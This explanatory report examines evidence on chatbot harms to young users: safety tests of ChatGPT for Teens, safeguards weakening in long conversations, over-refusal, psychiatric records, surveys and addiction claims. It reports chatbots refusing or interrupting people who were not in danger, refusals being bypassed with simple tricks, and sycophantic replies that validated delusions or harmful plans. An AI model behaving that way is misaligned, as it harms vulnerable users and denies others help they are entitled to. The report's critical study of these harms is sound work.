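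The alerts to parents did worst, as Tech Times UK reported in *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). That ratio may exaggerate the problem, since a parent hardly needs a separate alert for each message. More worryingly, over a dozen new accounts, all linked to a parent's, produced no alert even when the tester explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. An earlier Common Sense Media assessment found that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late.

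ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. The institute infers that the system sends alerts only after such a history builds up, but older accounts would also have had more time for the controls to become active. Testers could check which explanation is right by linking an account to a parent's, using it for homework for a month and only then mentioning suicide. OpenAI's objection does less to explain the missing referrals, because ChatGPT can give a crisis number whether or not a parent has linked an account. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, so it has no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

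In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate published "Safety Not Found", another test of ChatGPT with simulated children. It judged 41% of the replies harmful, and 82% when researchers used simple tricks to get round refusals, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The centre says ChatGPT suggested ways to self-harm, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's result from a month earlier. The two groups may have worded their requests differently or disagreed about what counts as an instruction. The centre is also helping Oregon with its suit against OpenAI, so it would help if someone without a stake graded the same replies.

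The fall from 53% to 41% is evidence of progress only if the researchers used the same messages and accessed ChatGPT in the same way both times. The 2025 test showed that swapping a few messages could change the total by 12 percentage points.

Some findings from 2025 are out of date. The 53% figure is for GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, and McBain's 78% is also for a version of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier. "Fake Friend" found that ChatGPT had no parental controls, but ChatGPT gained them in September 2025. Even the violence test is a year old, and its ranking may not apply to those companies' current chatbots. Refusals still seem easy to get around, since the centre reported this in both 2025 and 2026.

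Older test results are still useful for assessing earlier deaths. For example, a test of GPT-4o from the summer of 2025 is a better guide to the chatbot Adam Raine used than any test of ChatGPT for Teens.

Developers also test their own models and publish the results in system cards, which they issue with new models. A score for self-harm or violence is typically the share of test replies that comply with the company's policy. Each company writes its own policy and chooses its own test messages, so a score of 99% from one and 97% from another would not show which model is safer. A company can also make its test harder from one model to the next, so a lower score may not mean a worse model. The scores are most useful when a company runs an old and a new model on the same messages.

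### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. A test that sends one message would record only the good reply. Even the two-hour conversations in "Fake Friend" were short compared with the months that some people in the lawsuits spent talking to ChatGPT.

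One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If the chatbot has already agreed with the user 50 times, it becomes more likely to agree again. Safety training that consists mostly of short exchanges may do little to counteract this.

Long conversations would produce more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being dangerous, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 87% chance of containing at least one dangerous reply. To find out whether safeguards weaken, testers need to send the same message early in some conversations and late in others, repeat this many times, and compare the failure rates.

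Writing hundreds of messages by hand is slow, so some researchers have a second language model play the user and respond to whatever the chatbot writes. Others start from real chats, as *DelusionEval* did. Researchers can give a simulated user any illness, but it may not behave like a real person who is frightened. Real chats are more realistic, although the user's later messages were replies to a different chatbot from the one being tested.

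SIM-VAIL, a 2026 audit by Weilhammer and colleagues, simulated users with several mental illnesses. The chatbots gave their worst replies to simulated users with mania, psychosis or depression, especially those who wanted the chatbot to glorify what they were doing, according to epachesky's *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*. Newer models still showed concerning behaviour, but less often. Grok 4 did worst and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, though both companies have since released newer models.

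For the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), researchers in Canada made 420 attempts to draw out harmful content in English and French, using several messages in each attempt. The rate of harmful replies ranged from under 2% for a system for software developers to about two thirds for a consumer product. "Fake Friend" also found harmful replies to be less common through the API than in ChatGPT accounts. Testers often prefer an API because it is easier to automate, but it may give them safer replies than a teenager would get in the app.

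Long tests also need to be graded differently. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for judging the whole conversation, because a harmless-looking last reply can follow weeks of harmful ones. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) applies a similar idea to antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants by assessing whether replies start, interrupt, sustain or intensify a user's movement towards extremism, including the stage at which the user's behaviour escalates. Graders will probably disagree more often about these effects than about whether a reply contains a dangerous fact, but the effects are closer to what the families allege.

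### Refusing too much

A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on most of these tests. But it would be useless to a widow who wanted to talk about her husband's suicide, and perhaps harmful to a suicidal person who had finally told someone. That person might take the refusal as a rejection, or switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

There is some evidence that chatbots can be too cautious in some answers and not cautious enough in others. Harini Suresh of Brown University and colleagues fed old transcripts of real chats to language models told to act as therapists, and licensed psychologists reviewed the results. The faults they found included agreeing too readily with a harmful belief and rejecting a person who was already lonely, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*. The models included GPT-4 and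 Claude 3 Haiku, both now old. 404 Media reported that the chatbots in McBain's study also hesitated to answer some questions from people seeking help, even though they answered some about methods.

Testers need to report both the share of people in danger whom a chatbot offers help and the share of other people it interrupts with a referral. Counting referrals alone doesn't measure either. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test conversations warrant a referral to a crisis line. A chatbot that gives the number in all 1,000 will miss none of the 100, but it will also interrupt 900 people who were sad, curious or writing a novel. If testers report only one rate, a company can improve it by making the other worse.

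A phone number alone may be a poor reply, even to someone in danger. A chatbot could also withhold dangerous information, keep talking, ask whether the user is safe now and who is nearby, and encourage the user to contact that person. Graders can check for each of these behaviors separately. They should do so for several kinds of user, because SIM-VAIL found that some changes that improved replies for users with one mental illness made them worse for users with another. For example, warm reassurance might comfort a depressed user but confirm a manic user's belief that he has a special mission.

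### From a bad reply to a harm

After its November test with simulated children, the Center for Countering Digital Hate said that the danger to children is real. That may well be true, but the test cannot establish it, because a simulated child cannot die, seek help or ignore what she has read. A careful test can establish how often a model gives a dangerous reply, such as 10% of the time, but only for the model, message and settings tested.

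To estimate the number of deaths, we would also need to know how many real people send such messages, and how often a dangerous reply leads to a death that a safer one would have prevented. If a million people in danger wrote to a chatbot and it answered 99% of them well, 10,000 would still get a bad reply. Anywhere from none to thousands of them could die because of it, and further testing with invented users would not narrow that range.

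## Are people who use chatbots more likely to harm themselves or others?

Answering this requires knowing both what people said to a chatbot and what happened to those same people afterwards. AI companies have the conversations but usually don't know which users later died, attacked someone or recovered. Hospital records and death registries show what happened to people but contain very little about their chats. Nearly every study so far has had only one of these kinds of information.

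### How many users show signs of danger

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in any given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and confidence). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so each of the first two groups had at least 1.2 million people and the third had at least 560,000. Some people were in more than one group.

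OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a higher weekly user count, more than 900 million, but no new shares. If the old shares still held for the 1.2 billion users OpenAI reported in September 2026, about 1.8 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning. That is a big assumption, because both the users and the model have changed.

OpenAI made its estimates by writing detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, asking outside clinicians to review them, and using a system to flag such conversations. The company warned that catching a useful share of real cases means accepting some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, those errors would amount to 0.10% of users, two thirds of the published 0.15%. The system could also miss people who only hint at what they intend. OpenAI's announcement gives no error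 rates, so the true share could be well below or well above 0.15%.

OpenAI's weekly figure also gives little indication of the yearly share. That share would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but nearly 8% if they were different people each week. This makes the figure hard to compare with ordinary surveys, such as one from 2023 in which 20.4% of US high school students said they had considered attempting suicide.

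These figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. They count people who are in distress while using it, and OpenAI had no comparison group of similar people who don't use it. The share could rise for a good reason, if people came to trust ChatGPT enough to tell it things they had kept to themselves. *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), a post on the suicide prevention blog Speaking of Suicide, describes the number of people who turn to chatbots in this way as both horrifying and a source of hope.

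### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Researchers in Denmark screened the electronic medical records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The records ran from September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, to June 2025 and contained more than 10 million notes. The researchers searched them for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

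Two of the researchers read each note separately and then settled their disagreements. They judged the notes on 38 patients to be compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of these cases mainly involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. The same search found 32 patients who seemed to have used chatbots constructively, such as for company or to talk through their problems.

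The broad definition of harm included asking a chatbot about suicide methods, even if the patient took no further action, and having delusions about a chatbot. A patient who believed that ChatGPT was spying on him could count as a case. People with psychosis have long had similar beliefs about radios and televisions, but people do not usually conclude that broadcasting made them ill. The researchers could not describe individual cases because they had to protect the patients' privacy, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved such beliefs.

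The study also can't show how common such harm is. The 126 patients were 0.2% of the total, but clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so many more patients must have used one without it appearing in their records. Clinicians were probably more likely to mention a chatbot when it seemed to be causing trouble, which would make harm look more common among users than it is. On the other hand, patients may have hidden some of the worst conversations.

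The researchers wrote that their results were by no means evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. The university was less careful in its summary, which says the study shows that people with mental illness who use chatbots "risk experiencing a worsening of their condition". The records do show that psychiatrists see apparent cases of this in ordinary practice, so the idea does not rest only on lawsuits and news stories.

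*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) has more detail about each case but a less representative sample. It analysed 185 online reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health, or from their relatives, partners and friends. Raters found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had apparently validated the beliefs. Fifty seems a little low if validation is the main way chatbots feed delusions, but relatives may never have seen the chats, and deluded users may not think of a chatbot's agreement as validation.

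### Surveys of users

In a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*). Of those who had asked, 43% did so at least monthly.

Of those who asked for advice, 25.0% called it very helpful and 66.7% somewhat helpful, but McBain and colleagues caution that a sycophantic chatbot might also get good ratings. The survey did not measure whether anyone had harmed themselves or felt better a month later. Among those who asked for advice, 63.3% had told nobody, which helps explain why chatbots appear so rarely in the Danish records.

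A larger survey of 3,466 US teenagers had much more alarming results. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. If the answers were accurate and representative of all US teenagers, millions would have had such an exchange. But nobody checked the answers against chat logs, and a teenager might count anything from a direct instruction to a clumsy reply in a role-play. Some teenagers also give outrageous answers for fun, which can greatly inflate the figure for a rare experience. Researchers could test the 14.7% figure by asking a few hundred of the teenagers who reported encouragement to self-harm to share the relevant chats.

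Comparisons between users and non-users can be confounded, because people who are already unwell use chatbots for support more often than others do. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for mental health support. Among users in severe distress, almost half had.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) compares users with each other to reduce this problem. Its 202 participants used AI for emotional support. Nearly all had received a psychiatric diagnosis at some point, and about half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The researchers asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged something harmful, discouraged the user from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. They then examined how this behaviour related to users' outcomes, after adjusting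 for distress, recent suicidal thoughts, self-harm and how often people used AI. This is fairer than comparing users with everyone else, but it relies on people's memories of what a chatbot said. Someone whose life has gone badly may remember its replies as worse than they were.

In that survey, 71.3% of participants were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so most had other help. Chatbots might still draw some people away from treatment. Ueda et al. (2026) surveyed 511 US adults who had seen a mental health professional, and 28.4% said they had gone less often since they started using AI for the same purpose. Some of them may have cut back because they felt better or could no longer afford it, and the survey doesn't show how many of them came to harm.

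Researchers lack even basic facts about suicidal chatbot users. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether they would turn to a chatbot if they were suicidal, and reported that nobody yet knew how common this intention was. The study had only 58 participants, all with significant depression or anxiety. Better measures of use are starting to appear. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* recorded young people's keystrokes in AI apps, so it did not depend on their memory or honesty. But keystrokes don't include the chatbot's replies, which are the subject of most of the allegations.

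### Suicide and violence rates since 2022

A study that follows people over time could record their mental health, then their chatbot use, then any self-harm. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no such study of how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or whether they seek help. Its four authors work for Crisis Text Line, where people in crisis exchange messages with human volunteers, so they have some stake in how chatbots compare with its service. Still, one good study would disprove their finding, and none seems to have appeared.

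No one appears to have published a comparison of suicide rates before and after chatbots spread. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret because other things changed at about the same time. In the United States, the crisis line 988 opened in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Suicides among young adults have fallen since then, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*. Someone who looked only at the date of ChatGPT's release might credit it with saving thousands of lives, when the hotline may explain the drop.

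Comparing states is a better method than making a single national comparison. Research on the 988 crisis line found that the states where use of the line grew most also had the largest falls in suicide, although the line may not explain the whole drop. Researchers could do the same with chatbots if companies published how much people in each state used them. Without those figures, a national rise or fall in suicide could be due to chatbots, the crisis line or many other things. Death certificates are little help because they have no standard place to record that someone had been talking to a chatbot.

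There is even less research on violence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* mentions one survey in which children who used AI more were also more aggressive, but being aggressive may lead children to use AI more. The review also describes two kinds of experiment that come closer to testing cause and effect. In one, adolescents took more risks when a virtual character encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them. In the other, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people more convinced that they were right in a dispute and less willing to take responsibility. Both results make it more plausible that a chatbot could worsen a quarrel. But people who become slightly more stubborn in an argument rarely go on to kill anyone, and killings are too rare for an experiment of this size to detect an effect on them.

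### Evidence that chatbots help

The best-known evidence that chatbots prevent suicide is a survey that Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2024 as *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. They questioned 1,006 adult students who had used the companion chatbot Replika for at least a month, and 30 of them (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The researchers had not asked about this directly, so the students were less likely to be just saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

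Like the families' accounts in the lawsuits, these 30 accounts cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. A user who says Replika kept him alive does know his own state of mind better than a parent would. But the survey could not include anyone who had died after using Replika, and it left out people who had quit within a month, perhaps because the app upset them. It also had no comparison group.

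Most of the 3% of Replika users who said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts would have survived without it, so they can't all be counted as lives saved. In a million users, 3% is 30,000 people. Worldwide, about 90 in a million people die by suicide each year, and even if Replika's users had ten times that risk, 900 would die. Relief from suicidal thoughts is still a benefit, if Replika caused it.

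A randomised trial can avoid many of these problems because chance determines who gets the chatbot. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built. They recruited 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the rest went on a waiting list. Among people with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used Therabot, much more than in those on the waiting list.

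Part of that difference may come from hope and attention, since people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. A fairer comparison would have been with people given something else to do, such as taking a self-help course or using an ordinary chatbot. The trial was also far too small and short to measure suicide, and the researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal. We can therefore learn very little from it about the kind of user in the lawsuits.

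Therabot also differed from ChatGPT in ways that probably matter. Its makers trained it on therapy conversations that experts wrote for it, and staff read its exchanges with participants. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot. OpenAI could not have people read the conversations of a billion users. The trial therefore shows that a supervised chatbot can relieve depression, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT affects depression.

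Older chatbots built for treatment are even less like ChatGPT. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* explains that some follow a decision tree and fixed rules. Such a program can give only the replies its developers planned, so it is unlikely to help a user develop a delusion over several weeks. It is also less able to respond to something unexpected.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed emotional conversations with it and found that people's messages tended to become more positive as a conversation went on. This is somewhat encouraging, but a person with mania might also sound happier after an hour of praise from a chatbot. The analysis measured only the mood of messages during the chat, so it can't show how people felt afterwards.

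Zuromski and colleagues say that text services staffed by humans reduce distress in the short term, but that there isn't enough evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It would therefore be unfair to demand such evidence from chatbots alone. Zuromski and colleagues also cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line even though the chatbots had suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing. If that is typical, most referrals that companies count may not lead to a call.

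### Lessons from television and newspapers

For decades, researchers have studied how films, television and news reports affect suicide, and even with better data they often disagree. A well-known example is *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a teenage girl's suicide, released on 31 March 2017. In *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates in the United States* (2019), Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues used five years of monthly death records to estimate how many people would have died by suicide without the series. Among those aged 10 to 17, the suicide rate in April was 29% higher than expected. The researchers estimated 195 extra suicides in this age group by the end of the year and found no significant change among adults.

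The rise was mainly among boys, which is odd if viewers were imitating a girl. Daniel Romer of the University of Pennsylvania reanalysed the data in 2020, allowing for the upward trend in suicides and for the tendency of one month's rate to resemble the last. He found that the rate among boys had already risen in March, before anyone could watch the series, and that the rise in April was no larger. He also found no effect in later months, and concluded that it was hard to tell from monthly totals whether the series had done harm. Bridge and colleagues rejected his methods, and the dispute is unresolved.

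Other studies suggest that some stories protect people. In 2010, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compared Austrian newspaper articles with suicide rates, and found that rates tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide but coped in another way. They called this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys talk him out of it. Randomised trials of such stories have since found, on the whole, a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people.

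In 2021 Niederkrotenthaler and others studied a song by the rapper Logic about a suicidal man who gets help. Its title was the number of the US crisis line. During the 34 days when the song attracted most attention, the line received 6.9% more calls than expected, and there were 5.5% fewer suicides than expected, a difference of 245 deaths. The margin of error ran from 36 to 453 fewer deaths, so the true effect may have been quite small. The song also came out four weeks after *13 Reasons Why*, so their supposed effects could overlap.

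These results make it plausible that words can make suicide more or less likely, and that the message matters as much as the subject. A chatbot could have either effect, since it can approve of a plan in one conversation and discuss ways of coping in the next. Its influence might be stronger than a television programme's because it replies to each person individually. But studies of songs and newspapers can't show how large that influence is.

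The effects of *13 Reasons Why* were easier to study than those of chatbots in two ways: every viewer saw the same episodes, which anyone can check, and the series came out on a known date. Chatbots spread gradually and say something different to each user, and outsiders can't read the conversations. Some changes to chatbots have known dates, such as the unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but OpenAI began withdrawing that update after three days. Chatbots should be easier to study in one respect, because a chatbot company could find out which users had received a particular kind of reply, and when, whereas Bridge and colleagues did not know whether any of the young people who died had watched the series.

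An effect of chatbots on suicide could easily go unnoticed in national death rates alone. Suppose that 150 young people die by suicide in an ordinary month. Chance typically shifts that number by about its square root, or 12, so a total within twice that distance, from 126 to 174, would be unremarkable. Now suppose that chatbots raise the risk by half among the 19.2% of young people who ask them for mental health advice, and that these people otherwise have an average risk. Total deaths would rise by 9.6% (0.192 × 0.5), or about 14 a month, which is well within the range of chance. Over a year, there would be about 173 deaths beyond the expected 1,800, while chance typically shifts a yearly total of that size by only about 42. The increase would then be noticeable, but a new crisis line, a recession or a change in drug use could also have affected the total over that year.

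## Are young users addicted to chatbots?

Compulsive use should be easier to study than suicide or murder, because if it were common, a survey of a thousand teenagers would find many cases. But it is hard to decide what to count as a case. Florida says minors have become addicted to ChatGPT, but the research it cites covers several things that can occur separately.

Heavy use refers only to how much someone uses a chatbot. A boy who writes computer games with ChatGPT for five hours a day is a heavy user, but he may not miss it on holiday. Emotional dependence can involve much less time. A girl who talks to a chatbot for 15 minutes every night may be dependent on it if she can't settle without it. Researchers usually call use problematic when it causes trouble, such as lost sleep or quarrels at home. Behavioural addiction is the narrowest of these terms because it requires both a loss of control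 and serious harm to daily life.

### Two tests for addiction

Most researchers who look for chatbot addiction use a list by the British psychologist Mark Griffiths, who argued in 2005 that all addictions share six components. *Frictionless Love* (2026) adapts the list to AI companions and applies it to 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities. The table below applies the list to Maya, an invented 15-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot every evening.

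| Component | Meaning | Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts and behaviour | Thinks about her character during lessons |
| Mood modification | The person does it to feel better | Talks to the character whenever she is upset |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it over time | Has gone from 20 minutes an evening to two hours |
| Withdrawal | The person feels distress without it | Was irritable on a camping trip with no signal |
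| Conflict | It harms relationships or other activities | Argues with her mother about it and has given up drawing |
| Relapse | The person tries to stop and starts again | Deleted the app in March and reinstalled it a week later |

Maya has all six, so by Griffiths's standard she is addicted. The World Health Organization's test for gaming disorder is stricter. Its manual of diagnoses, the ICD-11, requires that a person has impaired control over gaming, increasingly puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates it despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's life at home, at school or elsewhere. It must normally have lasted at least 12 months, although a doctor can accept a shorter time in severe cases.

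Suppose Maya started using the app five months ago, still sees her friends, sleeps well and gets her usual grades. Even if a doctor applied the gaming test to chatbots, she would not meet it, because she has no serious impairment and hasn't used the app for long enough. If a year later she were skipping school to talk to the character and had lost most of her friends, she would probably meet both standards. The two standards differ mainly in how severe the harm must be, since an argument with her mother is enough for "conflict" on Griffiths's list.

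No major diagnostic manual recognises chatbot addiction. The ICD-11 names only gambling and gaming as addictive behaviours, and the American manual, the DSM, recognises gambling and lists internet gaming as a condition that needs more study. Chatbot addiction could still exist, because manuals change slowly. Video games had been popular for decades when the World Health Organization adopted gaming disorder in 2019. But without a recognised diagnosis, each research team can choose its own test, and that choice can determine the result.

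### How many minors use chatbots

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted in September and October 2025. Sixty-four percent of them used chatbots. More than half of all the teenagers surveyed had used one to search for information or get help with schoolwork, and 47% had used one for fun. Only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

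In the same survey, 28% used chatbots daily, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that 12% used them several times a day and 4% almost constantly. The 4% are probably the most likely to have a problem, but some of them may be using chatbots heavily for homework.

Younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two thirds had used a chatbot, as had 58% of those aged 9 to 12. The survey also found that 24% used AI every day, but it counted writing tools such as Grammarly and the summaries in Google searches as AI.

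The Florida Attorney General's Office gives much lower figures for young children, 20% of preteens and 9% of those aged 8 or 9. The figures come from a 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open* by Anne Maheux and colleagues, who used data from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor a child's phone. The data cover only families who installed the app and miss what children do on other devices. In Common Sense Media's survey, 47% of the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet. The survey also counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot. Both may explain some of the gap between 20% and 58%.

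Regular use for emotional support seems to be rare. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 19.2% of young people in McBain and colleagues' survey had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt bad, and that 5.8% of those did so daily or nearly every day. That is about 1% of everyone surveyed (0.192 × 0.058), which would still be several hundred thousand young people across the US. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* found that about three quarters of students had used generative AI, mostly for schoolwork, and that few used it socially.

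### Who counts as a companion user?

These figures are hard to reconcile with Florida's claim that 72% of teenagers have used AI for companionship. That number is from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. The researchers defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", as quoted in Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). They told the teenagers that ChatGPT or Claude could count if used as a companion, and gave chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind" as an example. They excluded tools that only help with homework or answer questions.

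A teenager who once told ChatGPT about a football match could reasonably have answered yes. Even with a question that broad, 72% seems too high, because 64% of teenagers told Pew a few months later that they used chatbots for any purpose. Robb, one of the researchers behind the 72% figure, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with the models that power them, but that a lot of young people were probably still using companions.

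Narrower questions give much smaller numbers:

| What the teenagers reported | Share of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ever using an AI companion, possibly including ChatGPT | 72% | Common Sense Media, 2025 |
| Ever using a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% | McClain and colleagues |
| Ever using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
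| Using Character.AI | 9% | Pew, in Ben's Bites |

None of these figures measures addiction. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reports that half of teenagers use companions "regularly", but this seems to mean at least a few times a month, which would be a very mild habit compared with typical social media use.

Common Sense Media's 2026 survey came closer to measuring dependency. Of the children who used AI, 20% said it would be very or somewhat hard to go without it for a month, and 11% sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Among those who used it for homework, 16% had difficulty starting or finishing the work without it. Common Sense Media treated each of these answers as a sign of dependency. By that measure, 29% of young AI users showed at least one sign, as did 52% of daily users.

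The 29% is a poor estimate of addiction because none of the three questions covered serious harm or failed attempts to stop. A child who finds homework hard without AI might just be struggling with algebra. Only 4% showed all three signs. In an earlier study, Common Sense Media found that more than two thirds of 11- to 17-year-olds had trouble putting technology down or used it to escape bad feelings, so some of what it now finds with AI may reflect habits children already had with other technology.

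Among children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it rarely or never. Common Sense Media warns that this doesn't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

### The Reddit posts

Florida's main evidence for addiction is *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, a Drexel University study by Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025). Every post in the study came from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, but Florida's complaint says the researchers found that teenagers "displayed all six of the components associated with behavioral addiction" from using "AI chatbots like ChatGPT".

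The researchers searched the forum for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 that contained words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach". They later added "quit", "craving" and "I can't live without". After they removed duplicates and posts that had been deleted, 5,535 were left. They used a language model to pick out 497 that seemed to be by teenagers, checked these by hand and kept 318, written from 291 accounts. One researcher sorted the posts into categories based on Griffiths's six components and discussed the decisions with the team.

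Some posts describe serious trouble. One teenager skipped classes to use Character.AI, another recorded 89 hours of screen time in a week, and others lost sleep or stopped answering friends. If these accounts are true, a few of the writers might well meet criteria as strict as those for gaming disorder. A survey with three mild questions would probably not identify such cases, so the study helps show what the worst use looks like.

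These posts can't show how common such use is. A search for "addict" will find people who say they are addicted, while people who use Character.AI for an hour a week have little reason to post about it. The 291 accounts amount to about one for every 8,600 of the forum's more than 2.5 million members, but that ratio isn't an estimate of addiction, because most members never post, many are adults, and few teenagers give their age. The researchers would have found much the same posts whether the true rate among teenage users was 0.1% or 20%. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who recognised a problem and chose to share it.

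The claim about "all six components" is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers found each component somewhere in the 318 posts but didn't report that any one teenager had all six. They recorded mood modification in only 13 posts, so by their own coding at most 13 could have had the full set. That count may be low, since a short post can leave a lot out and the researchers counted using Character.AI to cope with stress as a separate category, with 39 posts.

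They also interpreted some components loosely. The most common sign of withdrawal, found in 22 posts, was being upset or frustrated by changes to the site. Some of those teenagers were grieving for a deleted character, but others may just have been annoyed by a worse product. The most common sign of salience was feeling attached to a character. Under tolerance, they recorded 13 posts about use that began innocently and only five about a growing need for more. *Frictionless Love* likewise renames tolerance "attachment to chatbot", which could describe anyone who has grown fond of one.

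Namvarpour and colleagues are more careful than Florida. They mostly write of "overreliance" and say they avoid the word "addict", though they searched for it because teenagers used it about themselves. They also found 18 posts in which teenagers said they used Character.AI less once they had friends, a partner or something else to do. This doesn't rule out addiction, since people often drink less when their lives improve, too. But it suggests that for some of these teenagers the chatbot was making up for something missing from their lives, and that helping them find company might do more good than taking the app away.

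### The Florida Atlantic survey

Florida also cites the survey of 3,466 teenagers by Sameer Hinduja of Florida Atlantic University and Justin Patchin of the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire, in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The sample was nationally representative, so it doesn't have the same problem as the Reddit posts. But Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* mentions no measure of addiction. The survey covered 13 kinds of bad experience, such as feeling manipulated or being asked for personal information. A teenager could have most of these in a first conversation and never use a chatbot again.

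In the main result, 47.1% had at least one of the 13 bad experiences, but it isn't clear whether that is a share of chatbot users or of all the teenagers surveyed. The university describes it both ways, while *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives it as a share of users. Of the teenagers surveyed, 60.2% had ever used a chatbot. If the 47.1% refers to users, about 28% of all the teenagers had a bad experience. If it refers to all the teenagers, 78% of users had one, which seems unlikely because the most common experience affected only 32%.

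Some of the other answers are surprisingly high. Among users, 60.1% had turned to chatbots for friendship and 49.2% for emotional or mental health support. The second figure is about 30% of all teenagers, compared with 12% in Pew's survey. Joke answers and the surveys' different wording could each explain part of the gap. Boys reported every motive and many of the harms more often than girls did, and 13-year-olds reported several of the harms more often than older teenagers did. Young boys may be more exposed to these harms or more likely to give joke answers.

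Two of Florida's other sources add little about addicted minors. In one, a trial by the MIT Media Lab, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent, but the participants were adults. The other, an article on the website Addiction Center, says that chatbots can become addictive because the emotions they cause release dopamine. Music and good food also release dopamine, so its release doesn't distinguish addiction from pleasure.

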